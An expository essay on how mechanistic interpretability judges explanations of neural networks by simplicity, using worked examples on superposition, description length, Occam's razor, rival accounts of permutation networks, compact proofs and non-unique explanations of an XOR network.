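# Simplicity as a standard for explanations in mechanistic interpretability

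## What mechanistic interpretability explains, and what makes an explanation simple

Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by identifying the parts and steps of its internal computation. Developers design the training process that sets the millions or billions of numbers inside a network, but nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, says that a good account of this procedure would let people monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, edit their mechanisms, and predict how they will act in situations nobody has tried.

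In mechanistic interpretability, an explanation is a description of a network's internal parts and steps that accounts for some of its behaviour. Many researchers in the field want that description to be short. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing the most concise of the faithful explanations built from separately describable parts. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, including when someone removes or changes parts of the network. Whether this preference for concision is justified depends on what counts as concise and what a concise explanation is meant to do.

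### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. In a network that recognises objects in photographs, one layer might contain a neuron that responds to wheels and a neuron that responds to car windows. On a photograph of a car, their values, called activations, might be 0.9 for wheels and 0.8 for windows. A neuron in the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight (a number fixed during training), adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. With both weights set to 1 and a constant of −1, its activation is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. On a photograph of a bicycle, with wheels at 0.9 and windows at 0, the sum is −0.1, so the activation is zero. This neuron is a crude car detector. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron much like it in the image-recognition network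 InceptionV1, which responds to wheels in the lower part of a patch of the image and windows in the upper part.

Many neurons have no such clear meaning. InceptionV1 also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues could rule out a subtle property shared by all three, because images optimised to excite the neuron showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. For language models, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Polysemantic neurons make explanation hard because the possible relations between their meanings multiply. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, which researchers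 can't study one at a time.

One way out is to stop treating the neuron as the unit. A layer's activations on an input form a list of numbers, which is to say a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A concept may correspond to a direction in that space, a fixed mixture of neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write this as a sum. If concepts 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, and W₁, W₂, … are their directions, the layer's activations are

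a = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

When concepts are directions, a layer can hold more of them than it has dimensions. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks do this by giving concepts overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with three colours in two dimensions. Red is at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87), which makes three arrows at equal angles. To read a colour back, we multiply the activations by that colour's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and add the results. When only red is present, the reading is 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others, and replacing negatives with zero gives the right answer. When red and green are both present, each reads 0.5, half its true strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and every colour reads zero. The scheme therefore works as long as colours seldom occur together.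 It also produces polysemantic neurons, since the second coordinate changes for both green and blue.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements on its own. They trained a very small network to store five concepts of differing importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, because overlapping concepts interfere less when they are rarely present together. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and researchers have recently disputed how far superposition is needed to explain single neurons.

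### Two approaches, and how to test their results

Sharkey and colleagues divide the field's methods into two kinds, one of which is reverse engineering. Researchers decompose a network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. They can decompose either activations or weights. The most common tool for activations is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called latents, with only a few active at once. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decompose the weights instead, on the ground that the weights do the computing.

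The other approach starts from a concept that people already have, such as "this sentence is in French", and looks for it in the network. The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier trained to read the concept from the activations. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · a + b),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here a is the list of activations, w holds one weight per dimension, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, so that p can serve as a probability. Researchers collect inputs, label each as having the concept or not, and adjust w and b until p matches the labels. In the colour example, a probe for red might have w = (10, 0) and b = −5. It gives 0.99 when only red is present and almost 0 when only green is. When both are present it gives 0.5, because the overlap has halved the signal. A dense probe may put weight on every dimension of the activations, while a sparse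 probe uses only a few neurons or latents, in the hope that a person can see what it relies on.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a layer but not that the network uses it, and Sharkey and colleagues advise treating probes only as a source of hypotheses. They also urge testing probes on out-of-distribution data, meaning data that differ in kind from what the probe was fitted on, because a layer with many dimensions contains many accidental correlations that a probe can fit.

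Researchers intervene on a network to find out what it uses. Ablation removes a part or sets it to zero. In the example above, setting the wheel neuron to zero lowers the car detector from 0.7 to 0. Patching replaces one activation with its value from another input. Sharkey and colleagues describe copying activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the copied activations carry information about the country. This test may not reveal information that the two prompts share, such as that the answer must be a city.

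Researchers use interventions of this kind to find circuits, subsets of a network's parts and connections that carry out a particular task. The field commonly judges a circuit by whether it behaves like the whole network on the task (faithfulness), includes everything that matters (completeness), and contains nothing unnecessary (minimality). These criteria therefore already favor small explanations. This preference involves a trade-off, because the three criteria conflict and no circuit is guaranteed to meet them all, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *Evaluating Explanations*. Averages can also overstate a circuit's faithfulness. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which circuits matched the network well over a whole dataset but poorly on individual inputs.

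### The straightforward explanation

If explanations only had to be faithful, they would be trivial to produce. For any network f and input x, one could list every multiplication, addition and comparison that leads from x to the output f(x). Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this trace the straightforward explanation in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. It has no errors or gaps, and formally it is a proof that the network returns that output.

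The trace is also useless to a reader, partly because of its size. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Stored at 16 bits each, those parameters take up about 1.07 billion bits, which would fill some 45,000 pages as plain text, not counting any intermediate results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score the trace against a list of qualities that philosophers of science look for in explanations. It does well on accuracy, precision and falsifiability, but fails on simplicity and several other qualities. It treats every input separately, so it cannot show what two inputs have in common, and it predicts nothing new.

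A mechanistic explanation must match a network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call matching the outputs behavioural faithfulness, and matching the intermediate steps as well explanatory faithfulness. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network, trained to add numbers and keep the remainder, that had learned to do it with Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking a signal into waves. The explanation "it adds the numbers and takes the remainder" matches all the network's outputs but misdescribes its procedure.

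A usable standard must therefore require both faithful steps and a property that the trace lacks. Simplicity is the obvious candidate for that property, but the word refers to several quantities.

### Three measures of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities that an explanation posits. Conciseness is the explanation's description length, the number of bits needed to write it in a fixed code. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. For each measure, a lower value means a simpler explanation.

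A toy example shows how they can differ. Suppose a small network takes two digits and returns the last digit of their sum, so that 7 and 8 give 5. Two explanations of the network both predict every output correctly. The first has one part, a lookup table that stores the answer for each of the 100 possible pairs. The second has three parts: one adds the digits, one checks whether the total has reached ten, and one subtracts ten if it has.

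By parsimony the lookup table is simpler, one part against three. For description length, take a code that spends 4 bits on each symbol, where a symbol is a digit, an operation or the name of a quantity. The table needs 4 symbols to say what it does and 100 for its contents, 416 bits in all. The rule needs 13 symbols, or 52 bits, so by this measure the rule is much simpler. Kolmogorov complexity barely separates them. The table is long but regular, and a program that runs through all the pairs and applies the rule will print it. (Had the 100 answers followed no pattern, the shortest program would have been nearly as long as the table.)

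| Measure | Lookup table | Three-part rule |
|---|---|---|
| Parts, counting the table as one | 1 | 3 |
| Parts, counting each table entry | 100 | 3 |
| Description length | 416 bits | 52 bits |
| Shortest program | a few instructions | a few instructions |
| Parts active on one input, counting each entry | 1 | 2 or 3 |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that it is often unclear what counts as an entity, and the table's second row illustrates this weakness. If we count the entries separately, parsimony's ranking reverses. Philosophers face the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Simplicity* distinguishes the number of individual things a theory posits from the number of kinds, and notes that a count of kinds depends on how one divides up the world. It also reports that parsimony and economy of principle typically conflict. For example, astronomers who posited Neptune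 added a planet but could leave the laws of celestial mechanics unchanged.

Description length depends on the choice of code. If the code had a symbol for "last digit of the sum", the rule would shrink to one part and 16 bits. Kolmogorov complexity is less sensitive to the choice of language, which can shift it only by a constant. But for objects this small, the constant can exceed the difference in their complexity, and no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity. In practice, researchers who want a number count parts or measure bits in a chosen code. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses "complexity measure" and "description language" interchangeably, a reminder that every such number depends on the vocabulary used for the description.

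A large advantage of counting bits is that it puts brevity and error on the same scale. Gauderis and colleagues measure a network's description by adding the length of the explanation to the length of the corrections needed to recover the network's behaviour from it. For example, the still shorter explanation "it adds the digits" takes 16 bits, but it is wrong for the 45 pairs whose sum is ten or more. Listing each exception with its right answer takes another 540 bits, and the total of 556 is worse than either explanation above. This way of scoring is known as minimum description length. Gauderis and colleagues prefer a variation in which they first fix a required level of faithfulness and then look for the shortest explanation that reaches it, because a network, unlike a noisy dataset, is known exactly.

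*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) shows that a complete and faithful explanation of a system whose predictions are exactly right has a minimum length, which depends on the Kolmogorov complexity of what the system predicts. Any shorter explanation has to leave something out.

None of these measures shows which of the two toy explanations is true of the network, but an ablation might. If the network uses the rule, disabling the part that subtracts ten should cause errors on all 45 pairs that sum to ten or more and leave the other 55 unaffected. If it uses a lookup table, deleting one entry should cause an error on only one pair.

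### Sparsity and readability

Sparsity, which means that few parts are active on any one input, often stands in for simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class the sparsity of an SAE as a kind of parsimony. It does count the entities used for a single input, but it doesn't limit the size of the whole explanation. Sharkey and colleagues mention a dictionary of 16 million latents built for GPT-4, and they point out that repeatedly enlarging a dictionary to make it sparser would eventually produce one latent for each piece of data. Such a dictionary would amount to the lookup table in the toy case, which has the best possible sparsity, with one active entry per input, but is the longest explanation.

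How readable an explanation is depends partly on its reader, not just its length. A zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe. They suggest that a useful explanation also needs local decodability, a term from coding theory meaning that a reader can look up one piece without unpacking the rest. Compression tends to make this harder. Familiarity matters as well. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity*, remarked that people call simple whatever their habits make easy for them. For example, Olah and colleagues were at first baffled by a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. In retrospect, they found the same neurons simple and elegant, a natural way to detect the edge of an object against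 a blurred background.

An explanation may measure low in bits even if no one can follow it, and how clear readers find it depends on the concepts they already have and the task they are doing. Gauderis and colleagues accept this for their own measure of complexity, which they call fundamentally subjective and replace with a computable proxy.

### What people claim for simple explanations

Researchers give several reasons for wanting the simple explanation, and the reasons do not stand or fall together.

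The boldest claim for simplicity is that simple explanations are more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold this view, counting simplicity among the properties that reliably indicate truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this claim from the more modest advice to adopt the simpler theory as a working tool, which needs a different defence.

A related claim is that simplicity picks out one explanation when the evidence allows many. Having only one possible explanation is called identifiability. The toy case suggests a difficulty, because counting parts and counting bits pick out different explanations.

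Other researchers hope that searching for simple parts will reveal the parts that the network really has. Bushnaq and colleagues look for components that add up to the network's weights and are each as simple as possible. The network should need as few of these components as possible at a time, and the rest should be removable in any combination. They consider components that meet all these criteria strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms. In a footnote, they add that this assumes that networks larger than toy models have true mechanisms.

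Another claim is that simple explanations and simple probes generalise better to new data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* notes that at most 2ᵏ predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer. Because there are so few short descriptions, one that fits a large body of data is unlikely to fit it by luck. This argument covers new data of the same kind as the old, but not the out-of-distribution data that a safety monitor will often encounter.

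The last, practical claim is that simple explanations are easier for people to use when checking a system, repairing it or building a monitor that someone can read. Establishing this requires a trial on a real task that compares the simple explanation with whatever people would have used without it, and counting parts or bits cannot replace that trial.

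## Rival explanations of a network that multiplies permutations

In 2023, two groups of researchers trained the same kind of small network to multiply permutations, but they described different procedures inside it. Both descriptions were short and matched the network's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the two mechanisms incompatible, and they use the dispute to argue that the field needs agreed standards, including simplicity, for choosing between explanations.

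### The task

A permutation is a reordering of a fixed number of objects. Take three cards in a row, A B C. One permutation swaps the first two cards. Another moves the last card to the front and shifts the other two one place to the right. To multiply two permutations, we carry out one and then the other, and the result is also a permutation. Shifting A B C gives C A B, and swapping the first two cards then gives A C B, so the product is the permutation that swaps the last two cards. Swapping first and then shifting gives C B A, so the order matters. When a product is written out, the permutation on the right acts first by convention.

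The six permutations of three cards, together with their multiplication, form a group called S₃. The 120 permutations of five cards form the group S₅, on which both teams did much of their work. The network receives a left and a right permutation, one of 14,400 possible pairs, and scores each of the 120 candidate products. Its answer is the candidate with the highest score. The network has a single layer of neurons, typically 128, between input and output. Each neuron adds a number that depends on the left permutation to a number that depends on the right one, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result then raises or lowers every candidate's score, with a separate weight for each candidate. After training, the networks get practically every pair right, including pairs held back from training.

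### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network multiplies matrices, which are grids of numbers. One can assign each permutation a matrix so that multiplying two permutations' matrices gives the matrix of their product. Mathematicians call this assignment a representation of the group. For three cards, the most obvious representation uses 3 × 3 matrices of zeros and ones that record which position each card moves to.

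On this account, the network looks up the matrices of the two inputs, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and compares the product with each candidate answer. To compare them, it multiplies the product by the matrix that undoes the candidate and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. With the 3 × 3 grids, this sum counts the cards that end up where they started. The right answer has the largest sum, 3, because undoing it puts all three cards back, while undoing a wrong answer leaves at most one card in place.

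For five cards, the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely used 4 × 4 matrices and a one-number representation of parity (whether a reordering takes an even or an odd number of swaps). These two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores and almost all of the variation in its input weights. When they removed the part of the hidden activations that matched the 4 × 4 product matrix, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the roughly 4.8 that random guessing gives. Yet this part made up only 11.3% of the variation in the relevant neurons. Most of the rest reflected the two input matrices separately, and removing it did not hurt performance.

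In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except for parity. They did find neurons that respond to cosets. In the simplest case, a coset is the set of all permutations that move the card in one given position to another given position.

We can see how a neuron detects a coset by following one card and checking whether the product of two permutations leaves it in first place. The right permutation moves the first card to position k, and the left permutation then moves the card in position l to first place, so the first card ends up first exactly when k equals l. Suppose the left permutation contributes 2, 0 or −2 to the neuron's input when l is 1, 2 or 3, and the right permutation contributes −2, 0 or 2 when k is 1, 2 or 3. The total is then zero whenever k equals l. In the example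 above, the shift moves the first card to position 2 and the swap moves the card in position 2 to the front, so the total is 0 + 0. If the left permutation had kept the front card in place, the total would have been 2 + 0, and the neuron would have fired.

A negative total also gives zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed must handle those cases. If either neuron fires, the product does not move that card to that place, and the network favours candidates that also don't. Five cards give 25 combinations of starting and finishing position, which together identify one permutation. Other neurons apply the same principle to more complicated sets.

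Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the permutations of six objects. More than 99.2% of the neurons showed some concentration on cosets. Removing the S₅ neurons that showed none left the accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks. According to the coset account, a neuron loses useful information when it replaces negative totals with zero, so the network should do better if its neurons drop the minus sign instead. When Stander and colleagues made this change, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They point out that the matrix account does not predict this improvement.

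The network's outputs could not show which explanation was right, because both give the same number with the 3 × 3 grids. The diagonal sum counts the positions on which the right answer and a candidate agree, which equals the number of cosets they share. The disagreement is therefore about explanatory rather than behavioural faithfulness.

It is also unclear which account is simpler. The matrix account gives one method for every finite group, but it requires a layer of neurons to multiply grids of numbers. The coset account needs only addition and a test for zero, but it has to assign each neuron one of the 156 subgroups of S₅ (smaller groups inside the group, from which the cosets come). Neither team measured the length of its explanation.

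### Simplicity as one virtue among several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that without shared criteria, researchers who face such a choice will either suspend judgement or follow their own taste. They take their criteria from four traditions in the philosophy of science and call them explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation assigns to the observations it was built on, and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to later ones. A good explanation should also rule out many possibilities, connect separate observations (unification) and appeal to general laws. They put most weight on simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary when deciding between rivals.

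Ayonrinde and Jaburi base one of their arguments for simplicity on the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's view that we understand a series of observations when we have a shorter description from which we can reproduce them or predict new ones. A network that generalises has picked up regularities in its training data, and an explanation that captures those regularities should be shorter than a record of everything the network does. This argument supports compression as part of understanding, but it does not show that the shorter of two compressed accounts is the true one.

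They illustrate the link between simplicity and truth with a historical example. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre and had the planets move on epicycles (small circles that ride on larger ones), while the Copernican system had elliptical orbits around the sun. They say that both could fit the data and that we ought to prefer the second because it is simpler. However, the ellipses came from Kepler, and Copernicus himself kept circles and epicycles.

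The demand that an explanation be hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. In Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. This makes a testable prediction, that winter arrives everywhere at once, but we could swap the goddess for any other character and predict the same thing. The explanation from the tilt of the Earth's axis has no such spare parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express the idea as a formula:

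hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Here Acc(E) is the accuracy of explanation E and k(E) is its complexity, by whichever measure one chooses. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise this score. If k is a length in bits, the score is the negative of the minimum-description-length sum.

The three-card task, which has six permutations and 36 pairs, shows how the formula behaves. All quantities here are in bits, so logarithms are base 2. One explanation is a table of all 36 answers. Specifying one of six permutations takes 2.58 bits, so the table takes 93 bits, and it gives every right answer a probability of 1. A rival explanation uses only parity. It records whether each permutation is even or odd (6 bits) and whether each of the four combinations of even and odd produces an even or odd result (4 bits). Three permutations are even and three are odd, so this explanation always leaves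 three candidates and gives the right one a probability of 1/3.

| Explanation of 36 products | log Acc(E) | k(E) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all six answers equally likely) | −93 | 0 | −93 |
| Table of answers | 0 | 93 | −93 |
| Parity only | −57 | 10 | −67 |

The table scores no better than having no explanation, because it compresses nothing. The parity explanation scores higher and is hard to vary. Flipping any of its ten bits would give some right answers a probability of zero and send the score to minus infinity. Adding the answer for one pair would take almost 7 bits and gain less than 2. Yet the parity explanation doesn't identify any of the products. It correctly describes part of the mechanism (every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two parity neurons), but it leaves out most of it. A complete rule would score higher only if it took fewer than 67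 bits. An explanation can therefore score well on this formula and still have a large gap.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply their framework to current methods and find that four virtues are often neglected: simplicity, unification, the related ability to explain several observations jointly, and appeal to general principles. For example, researchers usually study one circuit at a time and give no credit to an explanation that uses the same parts for two tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a network's features without looking for laws to naming beetles without learning anything about evolution. They concede that the field has not yet settled on a suitable definition of simplicity.

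### Does simplicity indicate truth?

The advice to prefer simpler hypotheses goes by the name of Occam's razor, and computer scientists have offered a theorem in its support. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved it in 1987, within a theory known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner sees m examples, drawn at random and labelled by an unknown rule, and picks a hypothesis that fits all of them. If a hypothesis is wrong on at least a fraction ε of cases, the chance that it fits m independent examples is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. If the learner considers only C hypotheses, the chance that any bad one survives is at most

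C(1 − ε)ᵐ.

About a million hypotheses can be described in 20 bits. The chance that any of them is wrong on 5% of cases and still fits all 500 examples is about eight in a million. People usually take this as a reason to favour short hypotheses.

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann disputed this reading in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020). The bound depends on the number of hypotheses, C, but not on how simple they are, so a learner choosing among C very complicated hypotheses would get the same guarantee. Herrmann proved a very similar theorem that, interpreted the same way, would be a reason to prefer the most complex hypotheses. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes the same point in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, where he argues that even a random selection of rules would work if it were sparse enough.

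Herrmann also objected that the theorem helps only if some hypothesis on the learner's list fits the data, and the learner does not know the true rule in advance. Herrmann concluded that the argument rests on an unstated assumption that every list contains something similar enough to the truth. A second, familiar problem Herrmann raised is that description length depends on the choice of code.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that simple and complex hypotheses are not interchangeable in this way. Complexity cannot go below zero but often has no upper limit, so there may be no "most complex" hypotheses to choose. The lower limit also solves the problem of the list, because a learner can begin with the shortest hypotheses and raise the maximum length until the list includes the true rule, without knowing anything else about that rule.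 A learner who restricts the list in some other way needs prior knowledge to be sure that it includes the true rule. For example, they describe an algorithm that searches only hypotheses whose code numbers come from a formula involving certain primes, which works very well for someone who already knows that the true rule has such a number.

On the main question, though, Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simpler hypotheses more likely to be true. Averaged over all possible rules, a learner who prefers simplicity does no better than one who guesses. They defend the preference on pragmatic grounds, because ordering hypotheses by length is a convenient way to keep the search small when we know little. Shalizi, in *Occam's Razor* (2016), also doubts that simpler theories are likelier to be true, and prefers the philosopher Kevin Kelly's view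 that following the razor gets us to the truth faster. He adds that Kelly's theorems so far depend on less than compelling definitions of "complexity" and "faster". Tom Sterkenburg defends a qualified version of the razor in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023). It applies to whole classes of hypotheses, not to individual ones, and its justification is relative to the class a learner has chosen.

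Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that simplicity indicates truth therefore needs support from something other than the learning theorem. Some may come from work cited by Keinath-Esmail and Louis, in which neural networks had a strong built-in bias towards functions with short descriptions and learned complicated ones badly. If that holds generally, a simple account of what a network computes is more likely to be true, other things being equal. But the two accounts of the permutation network agree on what it computes and differ on how, so a bias towards simple functions is not evidence for either mechanism.

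### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a test that doesn't rely on a general preference for simplicity. If we understand a network, we should need less computation to prove that it works than to try every input. Trying every input is itself a proof and gives the exact accuracy, but it is long and needs no understanding. A shorter proof uses an explanation to skip cases and must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, so it guarantees only a minimum accuracy. Gross and colleagues score a proof by its length, estimated from the number of arithmetic operations, and by its tightness, the ratio of the guaranteed accuracy to the true one.

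They tried this on the simple task of returning the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 small transformers (the kind of network behind language models), which averaged 99.92% accuracy. A transformer's attention step gives each input a weight, which is its share of influence over the output. In these networks, the weight grew by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the input, so 12 got nearly twelve times the weight of 10. The network then copied the number with the most weight to the output. The researchers built 102 proof strategies from this explanation and ran them on all the networks. The table gives four of the strategies, with the average guarantee for each.

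| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into separate paths and check only sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat the smaller numbers in a sequence as a group | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention step, with a cheap limit on the error | about 2 million | 31.6% |

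The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. It uses only part of the explanation. Even shorter proofs use more of it but guarantee much less, because the explanation is not quite faithful and its inaccuracies begin to weaken the guarantee. One family of proofs assumes that attention depends only on a number's size. Gross and colleagues found that these proofs gave tighter guarantees for networks where the assumption was closer to true, even among proofs of equal length. This is evidence that the test is sensitive to faithfulness as well as brevity.

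A more serious obstacle is that small errors add up. The attention step in these networks multiplies four matrices. Replacing the whole product with a simple approximation introduces only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. In practice the errors mostly don't reinforce each other, but a proof can use this fact only if someone can explain it briefly. The problem gets worse with depth. If each of 50 steps could increase a quantity by 10%, the quantity could grow by a factor of 117 in the worst case. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why the errors stay small, and suggest that future work might settle for arguments about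 the typical case.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi find compact proofs promising because the method assesses accuracy and simplicity together. Simplicity here means how easily the network can be checked with the explanation's help, not how few parts the explanation has or how short it is in bits. A longer explanation may still give a shorter proof. In 2025 they described extending the method to much larger networks as an open problem, and cited forthcoming work by Jaburi, Mehta and colleagues that approaches it by fine-tuning networks to match their interpretations.

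### What the fuller account proved

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied compact proofs to the dispute over permutations. They found structure in the networks that both earlier teams had missed and that explained what each had observed. Jaburi also helped write the virtues framework, and Gross worked on both proof papers.

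Three cards can be represented by three arrows at equal angles in a plane, one for each card. Every reordering of the cards then corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the plane that moves the arrows onto one another. Chughtai and colleagues had found traces of the matrices that describe these movements, and the cosets that Stander and colleagues found record where each arrow goes. The same holds for five cards, with five evenly spaced arrows in a space of four dimensions.

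In Wu and colleagues' account, each neuron belongs to a pair of arrows and gives zero when the product of the two inputs carries one arrow to the other, much as in the coset account. They add a description of how the neurons fit together. The numbers a neuron sums are the positions of arrows along one fixed direction, which all the neurons in a circuit share. There is a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of arrows, and the weights on the candidates' scores come from the same arrows.

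Because of this arrangement, a candidate's score depends only on the extra reordering that one would have to insert between the two inputs to produce that candidate. The right answer's lead over its rivals is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs, and a single run of an idealised network that follows the account exactly is enough to check them all. The remaining step is to bound how far the real network can differ from the ideal one. If the right answer's lead is larger than this bound for a given pair, the real network must also get that pair right.

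Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and computed a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each. Checking every pair of permutations took 2.20 seconds on average. The proof based on arrows took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Its guarantees averaged 50.4%, but were near 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for most of the others. The proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either.

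The earlier accounts failed because they left too much unspecified, and a proof has to assume the worst case for each missing detail. Many different sets of numbers cancel out on a given coset, and some would also nearly cancel on other inputs, which would make the network unreliable. The coset account doesn't specify which set the network uses, and it only loosely constrains the output weights. The matrix account doesn't explain how the neurons multiply the matrices, which is the central step.

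Both earlier accounts were still correct about single neurons. All 100 networks had the properties that the two teams had described, including the networks that Wu and colleagues could not explain. In many of these unexplained networks, some pairs of arrows had no neuron, or the neurons did not share a direction. Wu and colleagues discovered these exceptions only because their proofs failed. The shorter descriptions held for more networks because they were less specific, which is also why they could not be used to show that any of the networks would give the right answers.

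A guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation. Turning the coset account into a proof involves judgement, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may have been unnecessarily pessimistic. The evidence for the account from interventions was also weak. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments of Stander and colleagues on a network to which the coset account could not apply, and got results in the same direction.

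The fuller account also clarified what counts as simple for a network. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn representations with small matrices more often, but the pattern was unreliable. S₅ has two representations that use 4 × 4 matrices, and the networks learned one far more often than the other. Wu and colleagues showed that the more common one needs at least five arrows, and so 25 neurons for a complete circuit, while the other needs ten arrows and 100 neurons. Ranking representations by the minimum number of arrows they need, rather than by matrix size, gives the order of how often networks learn them. Training favoured simpler circuits, but researchers could identify the right measure of simplicity only after working out the mechanism.

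## Many perfect explanations of one small network

The teams that studied permutation networks compared explanations that someone had already thought of. In a small enough network, researchers can list every possible explanation of a given kind and test each one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to find out whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that exactly one passes the field's own tests. They borrowed the term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely.

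### Two ways to search

The task was XOR, a logical operation that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The example network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, and it gets every answer right. Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations of how it does this in terms of logic gates, which are simple operations such as AND (both inputs are 1) and OR (at least one is). One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. A full explanation identifies the gates and the neurons that carry them out.

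Their first strategy was to find a circuit and then interpret it. They tried removing every possible combination of neurons and connections, and ran what was left as its own network. A circuit's error is the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the full network, so a circuit with zero error always gives the network's answer. For each zero-error circuit, they then went layer by layer and listed every gate that matched each neuron's activations.

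A neuron can match several gates because its activation is graded, while a gate's output has only two values. In a second network, which Méloux and colleagues describe in more detail, one neuron has its lowest activation when both inputs are 1 and its highest when both are 0. If we count activations above a low threshold as 1, the neuron computes "not both". With a higher threshold, the same neuron computes "neither".

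The other strategy was to start from an algorithm and locate it in the network. This is tested with the interchange intervention, a form of patching. Suppose the algorithm has an intermediate value for "not both", and we think a certain neuron holds it. On the inputs 1 and 0, "not both" is true and the answer is 1, while on 1 and 1 it is false. If we copy the false value into the algorithm's run on 1 and 0, the answer changes to 0. We then copy the neuron's activation from the network's run on 1 and 1 into its run on 1 and 0, and see whether the network's answer also changes to 0. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the algorithm and the network agree. XOR has four inputs and therefore 16 ordered pairs, and a perfect score means agreement on all 16 for every intermediate value.

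| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits with zero error | 85 | 59 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Algorithms tried | 2 | 56 |
| Algorithms found in the network | 2 | 4 |
| Perfect placements of those algorithms | 159 | 12 |

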